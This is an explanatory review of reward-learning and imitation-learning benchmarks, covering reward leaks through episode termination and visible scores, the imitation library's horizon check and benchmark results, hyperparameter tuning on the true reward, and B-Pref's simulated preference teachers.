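The seals wrapper hides parts of the screen by filling a list of rectangles with one colour, black by default. According to HumanCompatibleAI, version 0.2 added masks for seven games. These are probably the seven that Christiano and colleagues used, since the wrapper's documentation mentions an enemy ship count as something to hide. The developers added the masks after a user reported that the existing Atari environments showed the score.

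HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* acknowledges that most of the other games still show reward information. Their episodes have a fixed length, but they break the rule against side channels. The development log includes an environment called `Casino-Unmasked-v5`, so at least some of them are labeled as unmasked.

A mask can't remove every trace of the score. In Breakout, the missing bricks show the points earned so far, and covering them would make the game unplayable. Masks can also conflict with the rule that the observation must contain everything needed to compute the reward. Covering Enduro's speedometer hides information that is useful for driving, although a learner that sees four frames at a time can still estimate the car's speed from the movement of the road.

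### One robot, several environments

Even an environment unmodified for reward learning may exist in several versions. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares three versions of Hopper: the standard Gym version, the same version without termination, and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate collection of simulated tasks. In the DeepMind version, the robot has an extra joint in its torso, the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and episodes last 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls.

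One experiment compared several reinforcement-learning algorithms trained on the true reward, with 30 random seeds. SAC, a widely used algorithm, solved the Gym version of Hopper but struggled with the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. The choice of Hopper version could therefore reverse the ranking of the algorithms.

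Termination explains only part of this. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, SAC and ALM earned similar returns, while MBPO did worse. If a reward learner built on SAC does much worse on Hopper without termination, harder control is unlikely to be the reason, since SAC can still solve the task with the true reward. A more plausible reason is that the learner lost the reward information that termination leaked. For a learner built on MBPO, either explanation would remain possible.

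Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In the original work, which used a Hopper with termination, it learned a variety of hops and other movements. On the DeepMind version, where falling doesn't end the episode, the robot moved straight into still poses and stayed there. Voelcker and colleagues explain that poses are the easiest behaviours to tell apart when there is no termination. The original movements therefore depended at least partly on the termination rule, not only on the algorithm. Voelcker and colleagues didn't repeat this test on the Gym version without termination, so the robot's different body may also have contributed.

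### Revisions that change the reward

The Gym robots have changed over time as well. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes six versions, numbered 0 to 5. Most revisions before version 5 concerned configuration errors, the physics software or options for users. Version 5, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0, corrected several rewards:

- Some robots had received their bonus for staying healthy (roughly, upright) on every step, even when they were not. They now receive it only while they are healthy, which speeds up learning.
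- A penalty for contact forces had always been 0 because of a bug. The code now calculates it.

Version 5 also changed the physics of a walking robot whose right foot had less friction than its left. The announced corrections don't include new rules for when an episode ends, but users can now adapt the environments to other robots, which generally requires setting a new range of permitted heights for each one.

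The health bonus matters most in fixed-horizon versions. A standard episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so the old rule gave at most one bonus too many. If the episode continues after a fall, the same rule would give a Hopper that fell at step 20 the full 1,000 points for 1,000 steps, as much as one that stayed upright throughout. A rule that checks the robot's health would give the fallen Hopper about 20. The seals developers seem to have dealt with a related problem early on, since one of their first corrections is titled "fix reward calculation in fixed-horizon case".

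seals itself moved to version 4 of the MuJoCo environments in August 2023, so an unmodified copy lacks the corrections in version 5. Ecosyste.ms also lists an open report that seals doesn't work with version 3.1.1 of MuJoCo. To make a score reproducible, researchers need to state which versions of seals, Gymnasium and MuJoCo they used.

### The learner's own horizon

Even when episodes have a fixed length, how far ahead the learner plans depends on its discount factor γ. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that inferring a reward with a smaller discount factor than the expert's, and so a shorter horizon, often gives better results, especially when there are few demonstrations.

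Their explanation is a form of overfitting. With a long horizon, different rewards can lead to many different optimal policies, and a small set of demonstrations can't rule out the wrong ones. With a short horizon there are fewer candidates. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, γ the learner's, and N the number of recorded expert steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that the learner's policy loses compared with the expert's is no more than

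[2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ. The part before the plus sign is the error from limited data, which grows with γ. The rest is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ may be best.

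The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the factor 2R/(1 − γ)² drops from 20,000R to 200R, while the term for the shorter horizon rises from 0 to 90R. With γ₀ at 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R, so the guarantee is weak unless there is a great deal of data. Xu and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, inferring a reward from some of the demonstrations and checking the resulting policy against the rest. Their experiments on four tasks supported the analysis.

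A comparison on a renovated environment can still be unfair if one algorithm has a better-chosen discount factor. A low discount factor γ can also hide survival bias. In the three-state example of Kostrikov and colleagues, looping is no longer advantageous when γ is low enough, so a biased algorithm would appear sound if the researcher happened to choose such a value.

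## The imitation library and the effect of implementation and tuning

Repairing an environment removes side channels, but an algorithm's score also depends on its code and on how researchers tune it. The imitation library comes from HumanCompatibleAI, which also developed seals. Gleave and colleagues designed it partly as a reliable baseline, because a new method can look better than it is when researchers compare it with a poor implementation of an old one.

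### What the library contains

The 2022 version has seven algorithms. Besides behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues, it includes maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a simple baseline that estimates the density of the expert's behaviour, and DAgger. DAgger is a form of cloning in which the expert also supplies the right action for states the learner reaches by itself. Version 1.0.0 added an eighth algorithm, Soft Q Imitation Learning, as a beta, according to imitation's *Release Notes* (2023).

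GAIL and AIRL share a class called `AdversarialTrainer`, which contains most of the training code. Each algorithm adds its own discriminator. GAIL's is an ordinary classifier, while AIRL's has a fixed form that contains the learned reward. If both run with the same settings, a difference between their scores comes from the discriminator. If they were compared using the code released with the two original papers, the scores would also reflect every other difference between the two programs.

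The imitation library uses Stable-Baselines3, a general library, for reinforcement learning, and users can choose any of the seven algorithms in Stable-Baselines3. Earlier imitation-learning code was often written as an extension of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so replacing that algorithm meant rewriting much of the program. Stable-Baselines3 no longer includes imitation-learning algorithms, and its *Imitation Learning* page directs users to the imitation library instead.

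Automated tests run 98% of imitation's code. They catch crashes and many errors, but an implementation can pass them all and still learn badly, so Gleave and colleagues also benchmarked the algorithms.

The imitation library is still usable, but its development has nearly stopped. The current version appears to be 1.0.1, from January 2025, which mainly fixed a bug on machines with more than one processing device. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* still listed it as the newest more than a year later. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 95 open issues and no merged code contributions in the previous year.

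### The horizon check

The library refuses by default to train GAIL, AIRL or preference learning in a variable-horizon environment. The check works as follows.

1. The user creates the algorithm and leaves the option `allow_variable_horizon` at its default, `False`.
2. During training, the code compares the lengths of the episodes.
3. If it finds two different lengths, it raises an exception.
4. The user can then switch to a fixed-horizon environment or set `allow_variable_horizon=True`.

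Setting the option to `True` only turns off the check. The learner still receives the episode endings, and any survival or termination bias in the algorithm remains. The option's description in the imitation reference pages includes a warning about this.

Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual steps rather than whole episodes. Cloning never uses the endings of its own episodes. In DAgger, an early ending can change which states the learner collects, but the learner is trained on the expert's correct action for each state, not on a reward that the ending could distort.

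imitation's maintainers accept the override in three situations. One is research on the bias itself, such as a comparison of fixed and variable horizons. Another is a unit test that only checks whether the code still runs. The last is a complex task with a trivial termination condition, as in their Rubik's cube example. The maintainers don't officially support other uses and won't improve the algorithms for variable horizons, since better scores there "would not represent real progress".

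The check can't detect other side channels. A fixed-length Atari game with a visible score passes, and so does an environment that resets mid-episode and shows the learner a sudden jump.

### Two benchmarks of one library

The 2022 paper tested four of the seven algorithms on five simulated robots from seals, all with a fixed horizon and the robot's position in the observation. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with about 50 episodes per seed. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation gives later results for the same robots, with ten runs each. Each cell in the table shows two normalised returns, the first from the paper's returns and the second from the later benchmark.

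| Robot | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.09, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.92 | 1.19, 1.02 |
| Hopper | 1.01, 0.94 | 1.02, 0.92 | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.19, 1.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.99, 0.85 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.28, 0.46 | 0.94, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Gleave and colleagues concluded that their algorithms reach expert level except for AIRL on Ant and Walker2d, and DAgger on Hopper. They suggested that AIRL might not work well on Walker2d, and DAgger might not work well on Hopper; the original papers hadn't tested those combinations. For Ant, they pointed out that the AIRL paper had used a custom version of the robot.

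In two of the three cases, the later results make it less likely that the algorithm is inherently weak. AIRL's score on Ant rose from 0.09 to 0.98, and DAgger's score on Hopper rose from 0.19 to 1.01. Version 1.0.0 of the library came with newly tuned settings, but the environments had also moved from version 0 to version 1, so the improvements may not be due to tuning alone. AIRL got worse on Half-Cheetah, where its ten runs varied widely, with an average return of 938 and a standard deviation of 805.

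The experts differ too. The Hopper expert in the paper had a return of 2,631. The expert in the later benchmark must have scored about 204, because cloning's return of 204 counts as 1.00 there. If this version of Hopper still gives 1 point for every upright step and lasts 1,000 steps, a robot that stood still would score about five times as much as that expert. A normalised return of 1 would then mean that the learner had matched a very poor expert. This is a good reason to publish the raw returns next to the normalised ones, as both benchmarks do.

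Even the aggregate figures can mislead. AIRL's mean over all its runs is 0.79, but its interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, is 0.92, so a minority of bad runs lowers the mean substantially. GAIL's interquartile mean is given as 0.957, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.965 to 0.970 and must be an error.

The benchmark is a limited test of reward learning. AIRL is the only one of the four algorithms that aims to recover a reward function, and neither set of results includes preference learning. Behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, scored at least 0.84 on every robot.

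### How much the implementation matters

A published algorithm usually specifies a few ideas and leaves dozens of other choices to the programmer. The largest study of these choices is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, covering most of the differences between AIRL, DAC and related algorithms, and trained over 500,000 agents with it. The ten tasks used five MuJoCo robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from people and one with demonstrations from trained agents.

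Changing one setting at a time can mislead, because its best value may depend on the other settings. Orsini and colleagues therefore drew each agent's settings at random. For each value of a setting, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. This is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after fixing that value and trying 13 random combinations of the other settings, since the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

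One of the most influential choices was observation normalisation, which rescales each number in the observation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its effect was often much larger than that of the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, though papers tend to treat it as a detail. It helped in some environments and hurt in others, and the better way of computing it also varied.

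Regularisation keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate too early. Earlier work had concluded that some algorithms needed the gradient penalty, a regularisation method designed for adversarial training. Orsini and colleagues found that standard methods from supervised learning often did as well, and that the four easiest robots needed no regularisation. Without regularisation, however, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, less than a hundredth of the policy's. Comparing the methods at one ordinary learning rate would therefore have overstated the benefit of regularisation.

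The study also tested the reward formulas on five tasks in which longer episodes go with better behaviour. The positive reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others, but only when there was no learned reward for the absorbing state. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward's bias, more than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning. Kostrikov and colleagues had given the same explanation, and this study confirmed it across thousands of combinations of settings.

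*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) is a much smaller study. It compared behavioural cloning with six newer methods on four robots in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. The newer methods all used PPO for reinforcement learning, and every method had the same tuning budget. The table shows average returns over five seeds for some of the methods.

| Robot | Demonstrations | PPO on the true reward | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | GMMIL |
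|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 571 | 936 | 629 | 421 | 270 | 591 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 1,299 | 509 | −863 | 24 | 226 |
| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,114 | 1,006 | 13 | 445 | 1,193 |
| Walker2D | 1,107 | 536 | 220 | 281 | 322 | 645 |

Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) did best among the newer methods. It trains no discriminator, and its reward for a step is the step's average similarity to the expert's steps minus its average similarity to the learner's own. The ranking of the other five newer methods varied by robot, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank found no clear second choice. They recommended trying non-adversarial methods first, although GMMIL needed about 14.5 gigabytes of memory on Hopper, compared with about 0.6 for GAIL.

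Arulkumaran and Lillrank's GAIL return of 13 on Hopper is hard to reconcile with the imitation library's benchmark, where GAIL matched the expert on a version of Hopper. The simulators and demonstrations differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but one implementation choice could explain much of the gap. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave GAIL the neutral reward and left out the absorbing-state repair because they expected it to matter mainly in tasks such as reaching a target. Orsini and colleagues found the repair crucial whenever episodes vary in length. Without it, the neutral reward encourages a Hopper agent to fall early in training. Wang and Li also got a score of about zero from GAIL on Hopper with this reward. The explanation is incomplete, since AIRL used the same reward formula in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's experiments and reached 445.

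On Walker2D, PPO trained on the true reward reached only half the return of the demonstrations, so even a perfect learned reward might not have helped an imitator that relied on PPO. Orsini and colleagues found that PPO needs far more experience than the alternatives they tested.

These results also affect comparisons between named algorithms. Freire and colleagues had already found two implementations of GAIL with opposite biases on EarlyTerm. A shared library such as imitation removes many accidental differences, but the remaining choices still won't suit every algorithm equally. AIRL, for example, adds the policy's action probabilities to its discriminator. In the study by Orsini and colleagues, this hurt performance considerably, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. It may still be worthwhile for its original purpose of recovering a reward that transfers to new conditions, which their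 score didn't measure.

### Tuning on the true reward

Both 2021 studies used the true reward to decide which settings were good. Arulkumaran and Lillrank ran an automatic search that tried 20 combinations of settings for each algorithm and robot to maximize the return in the last five evaluations. Orsini and colleagues scored each agent by its average true return at ten points during training. This is a sensible way to find out what an algorithm can do, but the hidden-reward protocol is supposed to imitate a situation where nobody has the true reward. Tuning on that reward lets information about it reach the algorithm through the researcher's choice of settings.

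The number of options limits how much information passes this way. Picking one of 20 combinations conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Also picking the best of 100 saved versions of the policy (checkpoints) adds at most about 6.6 bits. A few bits can't describe a complicated reward function, but one bit, the sign of the reward, is enough for CartPole and MountainCar. If the reward formula is among the settings, a search that selects settings by true return will find the right sign even when the demonstrations contribute nothing.

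A fixed horizon closes this route, but tuning against the score still helps by showing which learning rate, network size or stopping point happens to produce good behaviour. In actual use, someone would have to find these settings without a score.

Tuning can also inflate a result through luck. If 20 combinations are equally good and their normalised returns are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the 20 will score about 0.87 on average. Running the winner again with new seeds brings the estimate back to 0.5. New seeds don't remove the information channel, however, because settings that suit the true reward will still suit it.

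An equal tuning budget, as in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison, prevents one algorithm from winning only because its inventors tuned it more. But it doesn't show which algorithm to use when tuning is impossible. An algorithm that works with 1 in 20 hyperparameter settings can have the same best score as one that works with all 20, but it will usually fail if the user has to guess the settings. Reporting the median score over reasonable settings alongside the best score would show this difference.

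### Choosing settings without the true reward

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), several of whom also worked on the study by Orsini and colleagues, studied this problem in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. They assumed that the true reward is unavailable both for training and for choosing settings, and investigated proxies for it. Arulkumaran and Lillrank, who tuned on the true return, cite this work as complementary to their own.

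One substitute is to hold back some of the demonstrations and check the trained policy against them, as Xu and colleagues did to choose a discount factor. This uses only information the learner is allowed to have. But a check that compares single actions can miss small errors that add up over an episode, which is the usual weakness of behavioural cloning.

The learned reward is another candidate, since it is available throughout training. It is a poor judge of its own policy, though. In GAIL the discriminator changes constantly, so a higher reward at a later checkpoint may only mean that the discriminator has become more generous. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) concedes that its reward can train an agent effectively and still be unsuitable for choosing a checkpoint. The paper calls this choice "blind model selection" and proposes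 a relative reward for it:

relative reward = discriminator's reward for the agent / discriminator's reward for the expert

Suppose that at one checkpoint the agent gets a reward of 30 and the expert 40, and at a later one the agent gets 45 and the expert 90. The later checkpoint has the higher raw reward, but the earlier one has the higher relative reward, 0.75 compared with 0.5. Using the relative reward is meant to cancel out errors in the discriminator, assuming they affect the agent's and expert's rewards in proportion.

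They cancel only if they are proportional. If the discriminator overrates a mistake that only the agent makes, the numerator rises but not the denominator. The ratio also becomes unstable if the expert's reward is close to zero, as it would be with a neutral reward after successful training. If the rewards are summed over episodes, a constant positive reward gives a ratio equal to the agent's episode length divided by the expert's. In CartPole, this ratio would identify a good policy through the termination leak, even with no access to the true reward and no useful learned reward.

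A third approach is to tune on tasks with a known reward and use the same settings on a task without one. Orsini and colleagues provide some support for this, since their results were still very competitive when they used the same settings on all their tasks, apart from the discriminator's learning rate and the observation normalisation.

In the experiments, AIRL's reward formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, but −log(1 − D) did better with demonstrations from people. Smaller discriminators and more regularisation also worked better with human data. Episode length may partly explain these differences. People decided when they had finished, so their demonstrations varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps and could not match them exactly. Only two of the tasks had human data, so these specific preferences may not generalise, but a researcher who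 had tuned on artificial demonstrations would have chosen the wrong formula for both.

In practice, developers can also watch the robot and keep the settings that produce good behaviour. This is legitimate, but their judgements are feedback too. If a preference learner gets 500 answers from a teacher and its developers then compare 20 trained policies by eye, both the answers and the comparisons count as feedback the method used. A benchmark that reports only the 500 answers, and compares the policies using the exact true return, understates how much feedback the method needs.

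## B-Pref and its simulated teachers

Most experiments on preference learning use simulated teachers. *B-Pref*, by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, is a benchmark with six such teachers, only one of which always answers correctly and in full. It also has four robot tasks and two reference algorithms.

### Why programs replace people

B-Pref simulates its teachers mainly to save time. On its robot-arm tasks, it allows the learner 10,000 or 20,000 queries per run. If each answer took three to five seconds, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 queries. Testing one algorithm on one task, with 20,000 queries per run and ten runs for each of six teachers, would take 1,000 to 1,700 hours of human work.

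The researcher can also compute an exact return, because the program's answers come from a known reward.

Earlier experiments mostly used a perfect teacher. B-Pref describes this as unrealistic because people make errors and have biases. It therefore measures how well an agent performs with a fixed number of queries and how much that performance drops when the teacher is imperfect.

### How a teacher answers a query

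Each query consists of two segments, each 50 steps long in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks. The program has four stages, and a researcher can switch off any of them.

1. **Skip.** If both segments have a total reward below a threshold, the teacher discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. **Declare a tie.** If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, the teacher answers that the segments are equally good, and the learner trains towards an even split.
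3. **Sample a preference.** Otherwise, the teacher picks a segment at random, with a higher probability for the better one.
4. **Make a mistake.** With probability ε, the teacher reverses its choice.

The sampling stage uses the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·S(A)) / [exp(β·S(A)) + exp(β·S(B))]

S = γ^(H−1)·r₁ + … + γ·r_(H−1) + r_H

Here r₁ to r_H are the true rewards of a segment's H steps. The rationality β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the segment with the higher S. The recency discount γ gives earlier steps less weight, to imitate a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. It is separate from the agent's discount factor, which is 0.99 in B-Pref.

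Tasks differ in the size of their rewards, so a fixed threshold for skips and ties would mean something different in each. B-Pref ties the threshold to the agent's current performance:

threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × R

T is the episode length and R is the current policy's average return. The threshold is therefore a tenth of the policy's average return per segment, and it rises as the policy improves.

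Suppose that an agent averages a return of 600 in episodes of 1,000 steps. An average 50-step segment then earns 30, and the threshold is 3. A teacher with β = 1, γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and both thresholds switched on would respond as follows:

| Segment totals | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | skips the query, because both totals are below 3 |
| 30 and 28 | declares a tie, because the gap is below 3 |
| 30 and 25 | picks the better segment 99% of the time, or 89% after mistakes |

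The skipping rule assumes that rewards are not negative. In MountainCar, where every step earns −1, a teacher following the published pseudocode would skip every query, even with a threshold of 0.

### The six teachers

B-Pref's experiments change one setting at a time, so that a drop in performance has a single cause. The table shows how each teacher differs from Oracle, which has β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and no skips or ties.

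| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | often picks the wrong segment when totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | gives the wrong answer to one query in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold on | discards queries when both segments are poor |
| Equal | tie threshold on | declares a tie when totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the last steps |

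The appendix of *B-Pref* lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the Oracle teacher. The main text and the released code both use 0.1.

With γ = 0.9, the first of 50 steps has about 0.006 times the weight of the last, and the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. Suppose one segment earns 1 per step for its first 40 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for 25 steps and then 1 per step. Their totals are 40 and 25, so Oracle prefers the first segment. Myopic prefers the second, because its weighted totals are 3.4 and 9.3. The effect is weaker in the arm tasks, where segments have 25 steps and the first step has 8% of the weight of the last.

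The Stoc and Mistake teachers make different kinds of errors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a stochastic teacher as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons, while a mistaken teacher gets easy and hard comparisons wrong equally often. The learner models preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 and γ = 1, so Stoc's errors match this model and average out with enough data.

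The Mistake teacher's errors don't fit the preference model. If segment A is better than B, and B is better than C, the teacher picks the better segment 90% of the time in all three pairings. For the model to predict 90% for A over B and for B over C, the segments' total learned rewards must differ by 2.2 in each pair. A and C then differ by 4.4, so the model predicts 98.8% for A over C, and no learned reward can give 90% for all three pairings.

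An error rate of 10% may also be low for human labellers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between them at around 25%. Two labellers who each independently reversed 10% of their answers would disagree on only 18% of queries.

### The same β on different tasks

Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the true reward, because its choices depend on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. At β = 1, Stoc prefers the better segment 73% of the time when the totals are 30 and 29, and 99% of the time when they are 30 and 25. If every reward were ten times as large, the first pair of totals would become 300 and 290, and Stoc would prefer the better segment 99.995% of the time, although the behaviour in the segments would be the same.

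B-Pref uses β = 1 on all its tasks. Its walking tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards go up to 1 per step, and its arm tasks come from Meta-World, where the current rewards go up to 10. The table compares two segments whose average rewards differ by 2% of the maximum.

| Task collection | Segment length | Maximum reward per step | Difference in totals | Stoc picks the better segment |
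|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 50 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Meta-World, current rewards | 25 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

Stoc is therefore a much noisier teacher for a walking robot than for a robot arm. An algorithm may do well with Stoc on an arm task only because it received nearly perfect answers. Mistake doesn't have this problem, since it reverses the same share of answers at any scale.

Stoc's error rate also changes during training. An untrained walker might earn 2.6 in one segment and 2.4 in another, and Stoc would pick the better one only 55% of the time. The learner therefore gets the least reliable answers at the start of training.

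When a researcher combines several flaws, one can partly offset another. With a tie threshold of 3, a teacher with β = 1 samples a preference only when the totals differ by at least 3, so it picks the better segment at least 95% of the time before mistakes are added. The closest comparisons, where Stoc makes most of its errors, become ties. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five flaws to every query, so its teacher may make fewer errors on close comparisons than Stoc does alone.

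### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

B-Pref compares two algorithms that learn a reward from preferences and train an agent on it. One of them, PrefPPO, is the method of Christiano and colleagues with PPO as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO learns only from the current policy's behaviour and then discards the data, which protects it from outdated rewards but means it needs a lot of experience.

The other algorithm, PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), uses SAC, which stores all past experience and keeps learning from it.

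1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without feedback. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th most similar state it has visited, so it seeks out unfamiliar states.
2. The teacher compares pairs of segments from the agent's experience.
3. Three neural networks learn rewards that fit the answers. In B-Pref, their output always stays between −1 and 1.
4. The program recalculates the reward of every stored step with the new learned reward.
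5. SAC trains the policy on the relabelled experience, and the process repeats from the teacher's comparisons.

Pre-training makes the first queries more useful. An untrained agent that acts at random mostly twitches in place, so comparing two segments of its behaviour conveys very little. Relabelling is necessary because the learned reward changes after each round of answers. Without it, SAC would learn from a mixture of current and outdated rewards.

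Lee and colleagues tested relabelling and pre-training on a four-legged robot with 1,400 queries. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and pre-training improved it further. They also compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO on three walking and running tasks. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PrefPPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 queries. Pre-training also helped PrefPPO on two of the three tasks.

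In B-Pref's comparison, both algorithms use pre-training and choose their queries the same way, so neither factor explains PEBBLE's lead. The main remaining difference is that PEBBLE uses SAC and relabelling, while the other algorithm uses PPO.

### Four tasks with a fixed length

B-Pref has four tasks. In two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged robot (Walker) or a four-legged one (Quadruped) walks. In the other two, from Meta-World's collection of 50 tasks, a robot arm presses a button (Button Press) or sweeps an object into a hole (Sweep Into).

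All four run for a fixed number of steps, so the end of an episode doesn't reveal whether the agent has succeeded. B-Pref doesn't discuss the termination leak, but its threshold formula relies on a single episode length T. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) also describes episodes as lasting T steps. Experiments by Voelcker and colleagues showed that Hopper episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite also continue after a fall.

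B-Pref's simulated teachers only compare segments of the same length, so their answers don't determine the additive constant in the learned reward. This does no harm when episodes have a fixed length.

The benchmark also makes learning easier by giving the agent a short list of numbers instead of camera images. In Meta-World, 39 numbers describe the gripper and up to two objects at the current and previous steps, plus the position of the goal. Dense rewards, which rise as the agent makes progress, make learning easier too. If neither of two segments shows the button being pressed, a simulated teacher can still prefer the one in which the gripper got closer to it.

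Dense rewards give the learner much expert knowledge. McLean and colleagues report that Meta-World's developers could improve a task's reward by adding terms until PPO learned the task well. B-Pref's teacher computes its preferences from a reward that people had already adjusted to make the task learnable. B-Pref's developers chose dense rewards and numerical observations so that exploration and vision problems would not affect the results, and they suggest sparse rewards and images for future work. They also leave out transfer to new dynamics or starting states.

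### What the score measures

For the walking tasks, B-Pref divides the agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Unlike Ho and Ermon's normalised return, this ratio doesn't subtract the return of a random policy. If a random policy earned 50 and the agent trained on the true reward earned 1,000, the random policy would score 0.05 instead of 0. For the arm tasks, B-Pref uses the success rate as the score.

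The ratio also depends on the reference. An agent that earns 450 scores 0.9 against a reference of 500 but 0.5 against a reference of 900. If a researcher compares PrefPPO with PPO and PEBBLE with SAC, the two algorithms can therefore have similar ratios but behave very differently.

B-Pref summarises ten runs by their interquartile mean. This limits the influence of a lucky run, but the two worst runs could fail completely without lowering the score any further, which matters in a benchmark of robustness. The paper's appendix also gives the plain mean, which would reveal such failures.

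A perfect score on Walker doesn't guarantee natural walking. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the task's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. They then gave 200 answers themselves and trained a walker that used both legs. A simulated teacher wouldn't correct the one-legged gait, because its answers are based on the task's own reward. B-Pref would therefore give a perfect score to an agent that learned to walk this way.

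### Results with the six teachers

PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO on most of the tasks, with especially large gains on the robot arm. The developers tuned the settings of both algorithms separately for each environment, so a user without access to the true reward should expect lower scores.

Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never prefer the worse segment. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. B-Pref's summary doesn't place Myopic in either group.

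On Quadruped, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, although they give the learner fewer definite answers. A plausible reason for Equal's result is that it can declare a tie when two segments have nearly the same total, which describes the pair better than a preference does. Oracle has to choose even when the totals are 30.1 and 30.0, and the learner treats that choice as being just as definite as one between 30 and 5. Skip's result is harder to explain because the paper's discussion of results refers to skipping segments with similar behaviour, but its algorithm skips a query when both segments are poor.

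The developers tried one simple remedy for wrong answers, called label smoothing. They trained the model to predict the teacher's choice with 95% probability instead of certainty. The gains were marginal in a test on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries. However, a 95% target fits a teacher that is wrong 5% of the time, and Mistake is wrong 10% of the time, so the test doesn't show whether a 90% target would have helped more.

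#### Choosing and timing the queries

PEBBLE's results also depended on how it chose queries, as the developers found when they compared several methods on Quadruped. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random, and coverage-based sampling picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. Uncertainty-based sampling picks pairs on which the three reward networks disagree, or for which one network's prediction is close to 50%.

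Uncertainty-based sampling did best, while coverage-based sampling was no better than random and took longer. With the Equal teacher, uncertainty-based sampling led to more ties than the other methods but still produced higher returns. The developers think uncertain pairs give the reward model more information.

This advantage may not extend to easier tasks or noisier teachers. In Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments, uncertainty-based sampling gave no extra benefit on Walker or on a running robot. With Stoc, it could even be counterproductive, because a pair that is hard for the model to separate may have nearly equal true reward totals, which would make Stoc's answer nearly random.

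Changing the timing of queries brought no large gain on most tasks. B-Pref compared an even schedule with two others that had the same total number of queries, one that asked twice as many at first and one that asked half as many. The comparison used only Oracle, so it doesn't show whether timing matters when the early answers are the least reliable.

### Two versions of Meta-World's rewards

Scores on the arm tasks also depend on when a researcher installed Meta-World, because its developers replaced the original rewards (V1) with new ones (V2). *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) says they did so because users reported problems. It also says its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper because of the new rewards.

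The V1 rewards were variations on a single pick-and-place reward. For some tasks, even an agent that maximised the V1 reward would not have a high success rate. A preference learner that inferred such a reward perfectly would therefore score low in B-Pref, which uses success rate to measure performance on the arm tasks.

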